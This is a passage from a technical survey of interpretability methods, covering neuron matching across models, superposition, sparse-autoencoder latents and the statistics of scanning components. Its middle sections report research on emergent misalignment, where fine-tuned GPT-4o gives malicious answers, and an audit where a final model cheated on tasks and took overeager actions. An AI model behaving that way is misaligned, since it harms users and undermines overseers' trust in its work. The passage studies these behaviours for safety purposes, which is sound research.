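### Neurons have no fixed positions

The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, as mentioned earlier, and this is the main obstacle to comparing models. Take a network with one input x and two neurons:

output = v₁ · max(0, w₁x) + v₂ · max(0, w₂x)

| | w₁ | v₁ | w₂ | v₂ | Output for x = 3 | Output for x = −2 |
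|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1 | 2 | −1 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Network B | −1 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 10 |

Network B is network A with its neurons swapped, so the two give the same output for every input. A scan would still record a large difference between them, because w₁ is 1 in one and −1 in the other. Averaging the two networks weight by weight makes w₁ and w₂ zero, and the resulting network outputs zero for every input.

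Training favours no particular order of the neurons within a layer, so each neuron's position depends on the random starting weights. The 3,072 neurons in one layer of the small GPT-2 have about 10⁹³⁸¹ possible orders. Neuron 5 in one training run therefore doesn't correspond to neuron 5 in another. The same is true of attention heads within a layer and of latents in separately trained SAEs.

Researchers can instead try to match neurons by what they respond to. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, did this with five GPT-2 medium models trained on the same data from different random starting weights. They ran 100 million tokens through the models and correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other four. For each neuron, they took the highest correlation in each of the other models and averaged the four values. They then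 repeated the calculation with the other models' neurons replaced by random mixtures of neurons from the same layer, and subtracted the result from the first average. The subtraction is necessary because the highest of nearly 100,000 correlations can be high even if a neuron has no real counterpart.

Of the 98,304 neurons, 1,253 (1.3%) scored above 0.5, a cut-off that Gurnee and colleagues admit has no principled basis. The share was 4.2% in GPT-2 small. The neurons above the cut-off often had clear meanings, such as medical text or words that begin with a particular letter. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five new models through training and found that over 80% of matched neurons stayed matched at later stages. Ablating them significantly worsened the models' predictions.

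A scan limited to matched neurons would leave out more than 95% of the network, even under these favourable conditions. Neurons that appear in every model are also the least likely to explain why models differ. They could still produce hits, because correlation is unaffected by scale and a matched neuron may be twice as active in one model as in another.

### Controlled collections and fine-tunes

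Another approach is to train many models under controlled conditions. In *Hyper-Representations*, Schürholt (2024) studied such collections, called model zoos, made up mostly of small image classifiers. A second network learned to summarise the models' weights, and the summaries predicted properties such as a model's accuracy and how far its training had progressed. This is good evidence that weights contain information about behaviour, but the predictions use many weights at once, so they don't identify which ones are responsible for a behaviour.

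Fine-tunes of one base model avoid the matching problem because they all start from the same weights. Unless fine-tuning changes the network drastically, neuron 5 in one version still corresponds to neuron 5 in the others, and the same SAE can be used on all of them. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applied the SAEs of Gemma 3 1B to four fine-tunes of that model. It argues that any change in the latents must reflect a change in the model, because the SAE stayed the same. That is correct, but the SAE may have no latent for something the model learned during fine-tuning.

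A crosscoder deals with this by learning one set of latents from both models' activations. Each latent has a direction in each model, and researchers call the latent exclusive to one model if its direction is long there and short in the other. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that crosscoder training can produce some of the apparent differences. In one comparison, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones. A simulation reproduced this gap when 1,024 latents had to represent 700 known factors, but not when 4,096 latents represented 450. Crosscoders can also miss real differences. According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), existing versions are not sensitive enough to find the subtle changes that narrow fine-tuning makes.

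### Models with common ancestors

The repository Hugging Face had more than three million public models by 2026, but they are not an independent sample, because most derive from a few foundation models (Gilestro, 2026, *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*). *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models, including one IBM model with 146 descendants. Models in the same family resembled one another more than random pairs did, but the comparison used their published descriptions, such as licence and language, and not their weights or behaviour. *PhyloLM* (2024) inferred a family tree from the text that models generate. Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen models formed distinct branches, so related models do tend to behave alike.

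Suppose a researcher collects 100 models with the same architecture, 50 fine-tuned from base model A and 50 from base model B. The first group hallucinates on 30% of questions on average and the second on 20%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points within each group. A t-test of this difference gives a t of 10 and a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁶. Because the models in each group share a base, the scan in effect compares two models rather than 100. Any weight that differs between A and B, and that fine-tuning hardly changed, will be associated with hallucination about as strongly as the choice of base model is. If A and B were trained separately, that could be almost every weight.

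A mixed model can allow for relatedness, as in genetics, but it has less information to use here. Human parents pass on a random half of their variants, so over many generations most variants become separated from one another. A fine-tune inherits all its parent's weights at once, which Gilestro compares to asexual reproduction. The family tree therefore doesn't show which of the billions of differences between A and B matters. Comparing only the descendants of A solves this problem, but such a scan can find only the effects of changes made during fine-tuning.

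Ancestry can also be hard to establish. Some developers merge models by combining the weights of two or more parents. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) leaves merged models out because they don't fit a tree. Gilestro adds that developers increasingly train models on text that other models generated, so two models may behave alike without sharing any weights.

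### Few models and billions of weights

Gemma-3-4B has about four billion weights, so testing each one gives a Bonferroni threshold of about 10⁻¹¹. At that threshold, a researcher would need about 5,800 independently trained models to have an 80% chance of detecting a weight that explains 1% of the variation in hallucination. Gurnee and colleagues had five models. If two of five models hallucinate often and three rarely, there are only ten ways to assign those labels, so a permutation test can't give a p-value below 0.1.

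Testing activations instead of weights reduces the number of tests but doesn't add any models, and each new independent model takes a whole training run.

### The persona-features study

Researchers have made the most progress on a smaller version of the design, which compares a model's latents before and after fine-tuning. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* to study emergent misalignment, the tendency of a model to become malicious in general after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on separate sets of 6,000 examples of insecure code or of bad advice in areas such as health, law and car maintenance. They then asked the fine-tuned models 44 unrelated questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world, and had another model grade the answers for malice.

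Their search for the latents responsible had four stages:

1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the 44 prompts and applied an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on the GPT-4o base model.
2. They ranked the latents by how much their average activation had increased, averaged over nine misaligned models.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 latents at a fixed strength, and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment.
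4. They adjusted the strength for each of the 40, so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent, and kept the ten with the strongest effects.

The most effective latent ranked tenth by increase. It responds to the speech of morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" latent. Steering with it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and steering against it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The next three most effective latents, ranked 89th, 31st and 55th, respond to sarcasm. The other six ranked between 249th and 573rd. The size of the increase was a useful but rough guide. Four of the ten latents were in the top 100, where chance would put only about one, but none of the nine that increased most made the final list. Nobody steered with the roughly two million latents below the top 1,000.

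The study reports no p-values for the latents and no correction for multiple tests. With nine models, a correction at the ranking stage would have left few latents. If every latent were equally likely to rise or fall in each model, about 4,100 of the 2.1 million would rise in all nine by chance. A test that used only the direction of change would need at least 26 models to reach the Bonferroni threshold of 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. The nine models were also not independent, because they had the same parent and similar training data. A latent that rises after almost any fine-tuning would therefore rank highly too.

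Steering protects against most of these errors, because there is no particular reason to expect a latent that rose by chance to make the model malicious. But Wang and colleagues used the same 44 prompts to rank the latents, choose the best ten and measure their effects, so some of those effects are probably overestimated (the winner's curse). *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) requires a matched random control in its own experiments on the same phenomenon.

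The main finding probably doesn't depend on those particular prompts. When Wang and colleagues ranked the latents again using examples from the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona latent and the three sarcasm latents were all in the top 75 of 2.1 million. Two of the other six fell outside the top 1,000. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison in four open-weight models. Latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception again became more active, and steering with single latents produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

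Part of the study does compare models. Among the fine-tuned models, the toxic persona latent's activation increased more in every misaligned model than in any of the others. This comparison appears to include the models that Wang and colleagues had used to choose the latent, which makes a perfect result easier to get. Activation also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, a level at which the graders found no misalignment. It stayed fairly low in models fine-tuned on examples written by people, although the grader marked some of those models' answers as misaligned. Wang and colleagues suspect that those answers had a different cause, because they were often close to incoherent.

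### Latents that fell, and latents that didn't change

Ranking by increase ignores latents that fine-tuning suppressed. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the 1,000 latents whose activation fell most. The one with the largest fall is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models. Many of the latents that best restored good behaviour did little to make the original model malicious when suppressed, so losing one of them is probably not enough to cause misalignment.

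A latent can also matter without changing much between models. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) point out in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* that the latents that change most may not cause the behaviour, and that comparing models requires two closely related ones. They instead used one misaligned model and 35 pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts. They ranked latents by the difference in attribution, a gradient estimate of each latent's effect, between the good and bad answers. This found causes better than ranking latents by their change in activation between two models. More of the top 100 latents could steer the model, and their average effect was larger. The strongest latent, which responds to provocative political writing, raised misalignment by 53 percentage points.

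### A comparison in a model audit

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes an attempt to apply such comparisons to a full training process. Anthropic took transcripts in which the model had misbehaved, cut them off just before the misbehaviour, and had both the pretrained and the final model continue them. The final model cheated on tasks and took overeager actions more often, while deception and destructive actions were somewhat less common. The transcripts came from post-trained versions of the model, which may have inflated the final model's rates.

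Anthropic then had little success finding internal changes that could explain the differences. It found no clear correlation between the change in an SAE latent's activation during training and the effect of steering with that latent. Wang and colleagues had expected their method to work less well after longer and broader training than after a brief fine-tune on one kind of bad advice. The effects of individual latents also often changed during Anthropic's training. A latent can therefore keep its direction between versions of a model but have a different effect, in which case its activation alone can't explain a change in behaviour. In some cases, Anthropic had more success searching the training data for key phrases and commands, which led it to examples that had directly rewarded the behaviour.

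## Neurons that serve several features at once

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. Every scan of neurons relies on the assumption that a neuron is a sensible unit to test, which is doubtful for these neurons. For example, a neuron linked to false answers may also respond to French text and to chemistry, and suppressing it could affect all three. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

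### Why rare features can share neurons

Suppose a single neuron has to represent two features, X and Y, each either present (1) or absent (0). The network can set the neuron's activation h to X − Y. The next layer then recovers X as max(0, h) and Y as max(0, −h). This works unless both features are present, in which case h is zero and both recovered values are zero. Researchers call such errors interference.

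*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* calculates when sharing a neuron between features X and Y gives a smaller error than using it for X alone. If each feature is present on a fraction p of inputs, independently of the other, both are present on p² of them, and sharing gives an expected squared error of 2p². Using the neuron for X alone gives an error of p, so sharing is better whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.01, the error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without.

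The correlation between h and X is only 0.71, however rare the features are, even though the next layer can recover X almost perfectly. So a low score on a linear test is weak evidence that the network lacks a feature.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn such arrangements in training. Their networks had to compress a list of artificial features **x** into a few neurons and then reconstruct it as

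**x**′ = max(0, WᵀW**x** + **b**)

Each column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction of one feature. When a single feature is present at full strength, the errors add up to

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − max(0, ‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ max(0, Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature *i*. The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features. The second is interference, the false signal for feature *j* when only feature *i* is present. If two directions point away from each other, their product is negative and, without a positive bias, the interference is zero.

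Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two neurons to represent five features. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. They caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

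### Three features on two neurons

For three equally rare and equally important features on two neurons, the best arrangement is a triangle. Let feature A be a rare surname, B French text and C chemistry, with directions (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). The two activations are then

neuron 1 = A − ½B − ½C

neuron 2 = (√3/2)(B − C)

To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each of the two activations by the matching entry of the feature's direction, adds the products, and sets the sum to zero if it is negative.

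| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Values read for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B only | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| C only | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers any single feature exactly. It reads two at half strength, and it can't distinguish all three from none. If the features are independent and equally common, each has these correlations with the neurons:

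| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0 |
| B | −0.41 | 0.71 |
| C | −0.41 | −0.71 |

With 1,000 prompts, even a correlation of 0.41 has a z of about 13, far above any threshold used so far. A scan for A finds only neuron 1. That neuron also serves B and C, but the scan's result makes it look like a detector of rare surnames. A scan for B finds both neurons, and both also serve C.

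Intervening on the hits has side effects. Setting neuron 1 to zero removes A completely but also lowers the values read for B and C from 1 to 0.75. Setting neuron 2 to zero to remove B is worse, because the next layer then reads both B and C at 0.25 whenever either is present, so the network can no longer distinguish French text from chemistry.

A scan that ignores the sign of activations, as the H-Neurons score does, would lose more information. Text with only B and text with only C have the same absolute activations at both neurons, so the scan could not separate them.

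A narrow set of prompts can hide the problem. If none of the prompts contain French or chemistry, neuron 1 will seem to respond only to rare surnames. This may be common, because the toy networks tended to give opposite directions to features that never occurred together. So features that share a neuron may seldom appear in the same dataset.

### Pleiotropy and the status of a neuron

Geneticists call the effect of one gene on several traits pleiotropy. In untreated phenylketonuria, for example, faults in the gene for a single enzyme can cause both intellectual disability and unusually pale skin and hair. A gene found in a scan for one trait may also affect others, so a drug that acts on the gene's product may have side effects. Likewise, neuron 1 may affect more than the behaviour the scan linked it to, and changing it may have side effects.

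Genes and neurons have several roles for different reasons, however. A gene often affects several traits because its product takes part in several processes, or because one trait influences another. The traits can therefore be clues to what the gene does. In superposition, features may share a neuron only because they rarely occur together, so knowing that a neuron responds to French text may not help explain its part in hallucination.

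The comparison also fails at a more basic level, because a gene is a physical stretch of DNA, whereas the axes of a network's activation space may be arbitrary. Suppose the two activations in the example are numbers in the residual stream. If all three directions are turned by 90 degrees and the weights that read them are adjusted to match, the output stays the same. But A's direction is now (0, 1), so a scan for A finds the second number instead of the first.

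*ARO* (2026) describes this symmetry in transformers that use a common normalisation step called RMSNorm. Applying the same rotation to every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream leaves the network's function unchanged. Neurons inside a layer lack this symmetry because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, so a rotation would change the result. Elhage and colleagues call the axes defined by these neurons a privileged basis. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares these axes to the bytes of a computer's memory, which group information because the processor operates on whole bytes.

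Training may still give the residual stream's axes some meaning. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that special axes emerge in practice and cites work that attributes them to Adam, a standard training algorithm. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) found similar response patterns along individual axes of separately trained language models. The effect seems weak, since the axes of image networks are much closer to the best possible alignment. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70M and could not distinguish the differences between their residual streams from random rotations. An SAE trained on one copy reconstructed another's activations worse than a constant guess, but after a correcting rotation it explained 85% to 99% of the variance. A hit on a single axis of the residual stream is therefore much less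 trustworthy than a hit on a neuron inside a layer.

### Evidence from BERT and later models

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google gave a well-known warning about naming neurons in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They looked for the sentences that most strongly activated "neuron 221" in BERT's final layer. In questions from the website Quora, these sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with dates. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or bag.

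Bolukbasi and colleagues examined 25 randomly chosen neurons across four datasets and found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron. Two annotators independently saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of top-activating sentences for neurons, 82% of those for random directions, and 14% of sets of random sentences, so a clear pattern was not evidence that a neuron was special. The similar results for neurons and random directions are less surprising because these "neurons" were axes of BERT's final hidden state, which has no privileged basis. Neurons inside the layers might have shown patterns more often than random directions.

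Researchers should describe a scan's hits using text from several sources. Someone who scans trivia questions and reads only the ones that activate a hit most will probably find a pattern, but that pattern may not hold for medical questions.

Polysemantic neurons also appear in newer models. *DUNE* (2026) describes one in Gemma 3 270M that responds to passages about chemistry, biology and software, and another that responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose.

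A neuron can respond to several features even without superposition. If two features have perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, each neuron responds to both features, although the directions don't overlap. A neuron may also respond to a word with two meanings, such as "bank", before the network has determined which one applies. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) tested the second explanation in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, using 407 words with several meanings. In every model, two sentences with the same word in different senses activated more similar sets of neurons than two sentences with synonyms. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for synonyms.

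Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that common measures overstate superposition. In their data, about 57% of the input pairs that made a neuron look polysemantic shared a word, though they had chosen the words for their ambiguity. When they corrected a standard measure for this in GPT-2 small, only 6.5% to 10.4% of the neurons classed as polysemantic lost that label. Their correction, which they call conservative, leaves most polysemantic neurons unexplained by shared words.

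### What changes when a scan tests SAE latents

An SAE could in principle solve the problem in the triangle example. If it had one latent for each of the three directions, text with only B would activate only B's latent. Zero-ablating A's latent would then have no effect on the model's processing of that text, whereas zero-ablating neuron 1 did.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 numbers. Scanning the latents instead of those numbers takes 32 times as many tests, but with a Bonferroni correction it needs only about 30% more prompts to detect a link of the same strength.

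A more serious concern is that the latents may not match the network's features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others, and trained four types of SAE on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent, and the fourth recovered 43%. If real SAEs behave similarly, a scan of latents is most likely to miss rare features, which are best suited to superposition.

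On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, they compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose directions or activation patterns stayed close to random starting values. The restricted versions did nearly as well on standard tests. For example, they scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. However, one restricted version is less random than the description suggests, because its directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with their starting values, which still allows a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any other direction.

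Even when an SAE finds a feature, it may divide that feature among several latents, which researchers call splitting. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes how at least ten latents shared the information about the order of two names in GPT-2 small. Each was active on a small set of prompts, and the sets hardly overlapped. Splitting can also occur without any finer structure in the data. For artificial data with only two true features, an SAE with 1,000 random latents scored better on the training objective than the best SAE with two latents.

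Splitting a feature across several latents reduces the power of a scan. Suppose a feature is present in 10% of 2,000 questions, and the model hallucinates on 40% of those questions and 20% of the rest. A latent that matched the feature would have an expected z of about 6.5. If ten latents each cover a different tenth of the feature's cases, each has an expected z of about 2.0, and a scan with a threshold of 5 would probably miss all ten. Raising each latent's expected z to 6.5 would take about 11 times as many questions. Testing latents in groups could help, but not if the researcher groups them by correlation, because latents that are never active together are not positively correlated. Grouping them by the similarity of their directions may work better.

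In absorption, a general latent does not activate on some inputs because a more specific latent represents its feature instead. Suppose the word "short" has two features, with perpendicular directions **d**₁ for starting with S and **d**₂ for the word itself. An SAE can represent the word as **d**₁ + **d**₂ using two latents, each at a strength of 1, with a sparsity penalty of 2λ. If the latent for "short" has the direction **d**₁ + **d**₂, that latent alone gives the same result with a penalty of only λ. Training therefore favours absorption.

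*A is for Absorption* (2024) found absorption in Gemma-2-2B. One latent detected words starting with S fairly well (F1 = 0.81) but did not activate on "short". There, a latent for "short" carried the first-letter information. Ablating it lowered the correct letter's score, relative to the other letters, by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. Wider and sparser SAEs had more absorption, with average rates of up to about 35%. These rates come from a spelling task and depend on thresholds the researchers set by hand.

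Absorption makes a scan miss cases. A latent for medical questions might be a hit for hallucination but not activate on questions about aspirin, because an aspirin latent has absorbed the information that they are medical. Ablating the medical latent would leave the answers about aspirin unchanged. The aspirin latent could cause the same errors but activate too rarely to pass the scan's threshold.

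An SAE's reconstruction also omits part of each activation, and a scan of latents never tests that part. In SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, the latents explained at least 65% of the variance, so up to 35% remained untested. A component's share of the variance is a poor guide to its effect on the model's output. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports an experiment that split the vector for a concept into a small component, typically with 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping in another concept's small component put that concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped instead.

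A researcher can check whether the SAE missed relevant information by training a probe on the reconstruction error, the difference between the original activations and the SAE's output. If the probe predicts hallucination on new questions, the error contains relevant information, but this doesn't show which features are missing.

Finally, the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) depend on the random numbers used to start its training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B and found that different runs shared only 30% of their latents. A hit in one SAE may therefore have no counterpart in another. Checking for this requires a second SAE trained from a different start, because repeating the scan on new prompts still uses the same SAE.

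Hits may be more stable than latents in general. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the latents that reappear between runs carry most of the information relevant to the model's predictions. Those that don't reappear mostly respond to rare details of wording. These unstable latents lie in the same small set of dimensions across SAEs, though each SAE divides it up differently, so they are not pure noise. A joint test of those dimensions could therefore replicate when tests of single latents do not.

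Two latents with similar directions may also have different effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tested whether ablating matched latents changed the output of the image model DINOv2 in the same way. The share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11, so in this model matches were less reliable in earlier layers.

### Latents compared with probes and neurons

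Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether latents make better predictors than raw activations. They used 113 datasets, with labels such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. Their method starts with a marginal scan, which picks up to 128 latents with the largest mean difference between the two groups. It then fits an L1-penalised logistic regression to those latents. On Gemma-2-9B, this method beat probes on the residual stream in only 2.2% of datasets. It also had no overall advantage when there were few examples, unbalanced groups or wrong labels.

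When Kantamneni and colleagues took each latent's maximum over all tokens, the latent-based probes' share of wins rose to 19.6%, but the competing probes still used only the last token. After they added competing probes that could also combine information across tokens, the share fell to 8.7%.

One of their examples has an effect similar to absorption. A latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations, because it did not activate on the French phrase. A scan using only English prompts would have made it look like a near-perfect detector of the concept.

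Later work mostly supports the negative result. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial data with known features and found that linear probes reached an F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE, so noisy labels can't explain the whole gap. A newer design in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) was only marginally better than older SAEs on the same 113 datasets. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) used a linear probe to predict large errors in a model that analyses neutrino data, with an AUC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the study's checks.

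Unlike a probe, however, a scan is meant to find components that a researcher can examine. In *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), a study of sycophancy in Gemma 2, a probe on latents was less accurate than one on raw activations, but its large weights fell on a handful of latents, while the raw-activation probe spread small weights over thousands of numbers. *Position* (2025) argues that SAEs are weak at acting on known concepts but useful for discovering unknown ones. A scan for hallucination is a search for unknown concepts, since the researcher knows which answers are false but not which features predict them.

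Kantamneni and colleagues found an unintended confounder in a dataset of human and AI-written texts. A latent that separated the two with an AUC of 0.82 responded mainly to punctuation, which revealed that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. They later found the same flaw by running an ordinary probe over other text, so the latents made it easier to find but were not necessary.

Raw neurons may also be better units of analysis than is often assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that make Llama 3.1 8B match a verb to its subject, as in "the parents are". Using a gradient-based method, they found about 200 neurons that preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb when all other neurons were held at their averages. The same number of SAE latents did no better. Another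 task asked the model for the capital of the state containing a given city. Changing the activation of a single neuron made the model name the state instead in most of the 50 questions.

These experiments selected neurons by their estimated effects, so they don't show that an association scan would find the same ones. Scanning neurons avoids reconstruction error and the differences between SAEs, but the researcher has to check what else each hit responds to.

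## Behaviours that depend on many components together

When a behaviour depends on many components together, a scan that tests them one at a time may miss all of them. Suppose 4,096 of the neurons in Gemma-3-4B vary independently and with equal variance, and the model's tendency to hallucinate depends on their sum. Each neuron has a correlation of 1/64, or about 0.016, with that sum. A scan of all 348,160 neurons requires a z of about 5.3 after the Bonferroni correction. Since z grows with the square root of the number of prompts, reaching that threshold takes (5.3 × 64)², or about 115,000 prompts. A probe that adds up the 4,096 activations measures the signal exactly from a single prompt.

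### Adding up weak signals

In practice, the sum would not completely determine hallucination. If the sum's correlation with hallucination is 0.5, each neuron's falls to about 0.008. The table shows roughly how many prompts different tests would need for an expected z of 5.3.

| Test | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| Each neuron separately | 460,000 |
| A weighted sum of the 4,096 neurons, with estimated weights | 3,000 |
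| The total of the 4,096 squared z-scores | 1,900 |
| The correct sum, known in advance | 110 |

The weighted sum multiplies each neuron's activation by its measured correlation with hallucination. Each correlation is mostly noise, but across thousands of neurons the noise largely cancels while the real contributions add up. The researcher has to estimate the weights on one set of prompts (2,000 in this example) and test the sum on another (1,000).

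Adding up the squared z-scores requires no second set of prompts. If no neuron were linked to hallucination, the total would be about 4,096, with a standard deviation of 91. With 1,900 prompts, the link in this example raises the expected total to 4,571. A researcher who doesn't know which neurons to include could add up the squares for all 348,160, but would need about 18,000 prompts to detect the link. Real neurons are correlated, so the total varies more than a formula that assumes independence would predict, and shuffling the labels is a safer way to estimate its range when there is no link. Like a hit from group knockoffs, a high total links the behaviour to a group of neurons, not to particular ones.

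A scan can also test directions, such as the principal components of a layer's activations, instead of individual neurons. Testing only the first 100 components would lower the required z to about 3.5. But the leading components may represent the topic of the prompts. In the example, no principal component would pick out the signal, because all the neurons vary equally and independently.

### Polygenic traits and the omnigenic model

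Geneticists face the same problem with polygenic traits, which many genes influence. R. A. Fisher showed in 1918 that many separate genes can together produce a continuous trait, according to *Genetic studies through the lens of gene networks*. *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* explains that, for a typical trait, the strongest variants account for only a small part of the inherited variation, and tens of thousands of others account for most of it.

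Studies with larger samples find more variants, but the additional ones have smaller effects. *Genes and genomes and unnecessary complexity in precision medicine* cites a study of height in over 700,000 people, in which about 3,290 variants accounted for 24% of the variation. The 12,000 variants from the later study of five million people accounted for 40%, so each additional variant explained, on average, about a quarter as much as each of the earlier ones.

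To predict a trait, geneticists therefore combine many variants into a polygenic score. *A practical view of fine-mapping and gene prioritization* describes it as an estimate of a person's genetic predisposition that can use signal from the whole genome. In its simplest form, the score is the number of copies of each variant multiplied by that variant's estimated effect, summed over the variants. The weighted sum of neurons in the table works the same way.

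In 2017, Boyle and colleagues proposed the omnigenic model, in which nearly every gene active in the relevant cells affects a trait. A few core genes affect the trait directly, and the others act on these core genes through networks in which genes regulate one another. *Chargaff's second parity rule lies at the origin of additive genetic interactions* explains that these peripheral genes may outnumber core genes by 100 to 1 or more, so their small effects can add up to more than those of the core genes. *Open Problems in Human Trait Genetics* (2021) cites an estimate that over 71% of the genome's million-letter regions contain at least one variant that affects the risk of schizophrenia. For such traits, finding more variants is unlikely to explain much about the mechanism. *Implementing Core Genes and an Omnigenic Model for Behaviour Traits Prediction* notes that critics think the model oversimplifies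 complex traits.

Something similar could happen in a transformer, because its layers read from a shared residual stream and a change in almost any neuron can slightly alter the answer. With enough prompts, a scan for hallucination might list most of the network without explaining how the model produces false answers. A polygenic score is a researcher's summary, and no part of a cell has to calculate it. But a single later neuron in a network can calculate a weighted sum of thousands of activations, so the sum itself may be a cause that a researcher can find and change.

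### Combinations that hide each other's effects

Adding up the effects of individual components doesn't help if the effect of one depends on another. Suppose a behaviour occurs when exactly one of two neurons is active, and each neuron is active on half the prompts, independently of the other.

| Neuron A | Neuron B | Share of prompts | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Inactive | 25% | No |
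| Active | Inactive | 25% | Yes |
| Inactive | Active | 25% | Yes |
| Active | Active | 25% | No |

The behaviour occurs on half of the prompts where A is active and half of those where A is inactive, so A has no association with the behaviour. The same is true of B, although the two neurons together determine it completely. A linear probe on both neurons also fails. To find the link, a researcher has to subtract each neuron's average from its activation and then test the product of the two results.

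Gemma-3-4B has about 60.6 billion pairs of neurons. Correcting for a test of every pair raises the required z from 5.3 for single neurons to only about 7.2, so detecting a link of the same strength takes less than twice as many prompts. Calculating the product of the activations in every pair for 1,000 prompts takes about 61 trillion multiplications, which a modern graphics card can do within minutes. Ablating every pair on the same prompts would be impractical, because it would take about 61 trillion passes through the network. Scanning larger combinations is much harder than scanning pairs, because there are about 7 quadrillion sets of three neurons.

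But complete cancellation is probably rare, because it requires both neurons to be active half the time. If B were active on only 10% of prompts, the behaviour would occur on 90% of the prompts where A is active and 10% of those where it isn't, and a scan would easily find A. SAE latents are usually inactive, so they should seldom hide each other's effects this way. The scan would still be misleading about A, because A prevents the behaviour whenever B is active. A later component may also represent the combined result, and a scan could find that component even if it missed both neurons.

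### Components that compensate for one another

Redundancy causes a different problem, which affects experiments more than associations. If either of two attention heads can supply the right answer, removing one changes nothing because the other still supplies it. A researcher who ablates each head separately will conclude that neither matters. The interaction between the two is

effect of removing both − effect of removing A − effect of removing B

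If removing both eliminates the behaviour completely, this is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied such compensation in Chinchilla 7B, a language model from DeepMind. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer added to the top answer's logit, the score that the network converts into a probability. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. Some of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more. The rest came from late layers of neurons that normally lower the top answer's score and now lowered it less.

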